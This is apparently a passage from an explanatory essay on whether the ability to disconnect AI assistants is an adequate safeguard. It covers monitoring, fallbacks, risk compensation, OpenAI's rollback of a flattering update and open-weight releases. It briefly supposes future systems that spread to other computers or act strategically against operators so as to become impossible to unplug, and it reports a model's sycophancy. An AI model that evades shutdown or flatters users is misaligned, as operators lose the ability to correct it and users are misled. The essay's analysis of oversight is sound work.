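Some people regard disconnection as a cheap safeguard that works whatever caused the fault. Developers cannot predict every way an assistant will go wrong. A filter for dangerous chemistry does not stop flattery, but withdrawing the model stops both. OpenAI was able to begin the rollback in April 2025 before it had worked out why the update behaved as it did. The companies that host assistants already have the controls, so the added expense is mainly in deciding when to use them. Vermeer's opinion that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far fits this view. However, the safeguard still depends on someone noticing a symptom, even if they don't understand the cause.

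Others think the off switch gives false comfort, because the most dangerous systems are the ones people cannot unplug. Sourbut thinks enough of any one of his six properties would make a system very hard to unplug, and he mainly recommends not building such systems. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly list distributed systems, human dependence and difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

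A good record with ordinary faults could make people far too confident in the switch. Suppose that 99 out of 100 incidents each cause 1 unit of harm, and the last one, involving a system that has spread to other computers, causes 1,000. If the switch prevents all the harm in the first 99 and none in the last, it succeeds in 99% of incidents but prevents only 9% of the harm.

This is a strong argument against relying on the switch alone, but not against having one, since averting 9% of the harm at little expense is still worthwhile. It also applies less to today's conversational assistants than to future systems that might act strategically against their operators. For an assistant that only answers questions on its developer's computers, false comfort is more likely to arise because disconnection doesn't change what people already believe or where they go next.

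The remaining view is that disconnection is necessary but works only with monitoring and fallbacks. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that companies have to decide in advance how they will respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers the metaphor of a single switch reductive. Both told Hall that better monitoring is key to catching incidents early. Perez adds that people should treat failure in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal, so they also need safeguards for when the stop itself fails.

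The formula supports this view. In the earlier example, disconnection averted 18% of the harm. Better monitoring lets people act more often and earlier, and a fallback makes them more willing to act. If these raise *P* from 0.6 to 0.8 and *F* from 0.5 to 0.75, disconnection averts 36% of the harm with the same switch. A faster switch would avert almost no additional harm if the developer needed four days to notice the fault and ten minutes to withdraw the model.

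But easy disconnection is not necessary for every assistant. A small model that helps children practise spelling on a tablet may be safe enough even if nobody can withdraw it. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, which supporters of this view tend to overlook. People tell assistants about illnesses, affairs and debts, and a service that monitors conversations closely enough to catch every crisis also monitors users who are not in one. Testing the model with invented users avoids this problem, so developers should monitor that way as much as possible and read real conversations only in response to serious alarms. The third view is the most convincing for assistants that run on a developer's service. For models with published weights, it mostly means that developers have to put the safeguards in place before publication.

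### Whether a switch encourages riskier launches

A developer that knows it can easily withdraw an assistant might test it less. If so, easy disconnection would lead to some harm as well as preventing some. Road safety researchers call a similar effect risk compensation, where drivers who feel better protected may drive faster.

Suppose a developer makes two faulty releases a year and each does 100 units of harm without a switch, for a total of 200. If a switch reduces the harm per release to 25, the developer would have to make more than eight faulty releases a year to do more harm than before, so risk compensation is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit. But if the switch reduces the harm only to 80, three faulty releases a year do more harm than two did without it. Risk compensation is therefore most dangerous where developers overestimate how much harm a withdrawal can undo, as they can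 easily do with conversational assistants.

Taking more risk can be reasonable. Perez notes that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893. Better brakes allow a railway to run faster trains, and passengers may gladly give up some of the added safety for a shorter journey. Similarly, a developer that can correct an assistant quickly can reasonably release useful features earlier. This is less fair if the people who bear the risk don't benefit from the speed.

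There is little direct evidence on whether easy disconnection makes developers less careful, partly because every company that hosts an assistant can withdraw it, so there is no similar group that can't. The closest comparison is with open-weight releases, which developers cannot recall. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2's weights in full, but released the overly flattering ChatGPT update to all users within two days. Risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when protected, would predict this difference. But competition had grown in the six years between the two decisions, and OpenAI had come to see its early caution as excessive, which could also explain the faster release.

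Competition alone may explain hurried launches. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week in 2024 so that it could launch a day before a Google event. If that is true, OpenAI might have launched just as early even if it could not easily withdraw the model. Still, OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is easier to defend when the company can correct a system after launch, so easy disconnection may also contribute to early launches.

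The evidence about users is slightly better. Experienced Claude Code users who approve fewer steps but interrupt more often seem to accept more risk at the start because they expect they can step in later. They may instead have learned which tasks are safe to delegate. The figures don't show whether they have more accidents.

Possible risk compensation is a reason to decide whether to launch a system without relying on the ability to withdraw it, as nuclear regulators do with buried waste. Before each launch, a developer could estimate how much harm a fault might do before anyone noticed it, and ask whether that much harm would be acceptable. Withdrawing an update on its sixth day may keep the number of serious injuries from reaching a hundred, but the ten it could lead to in the first five days may already be too many.
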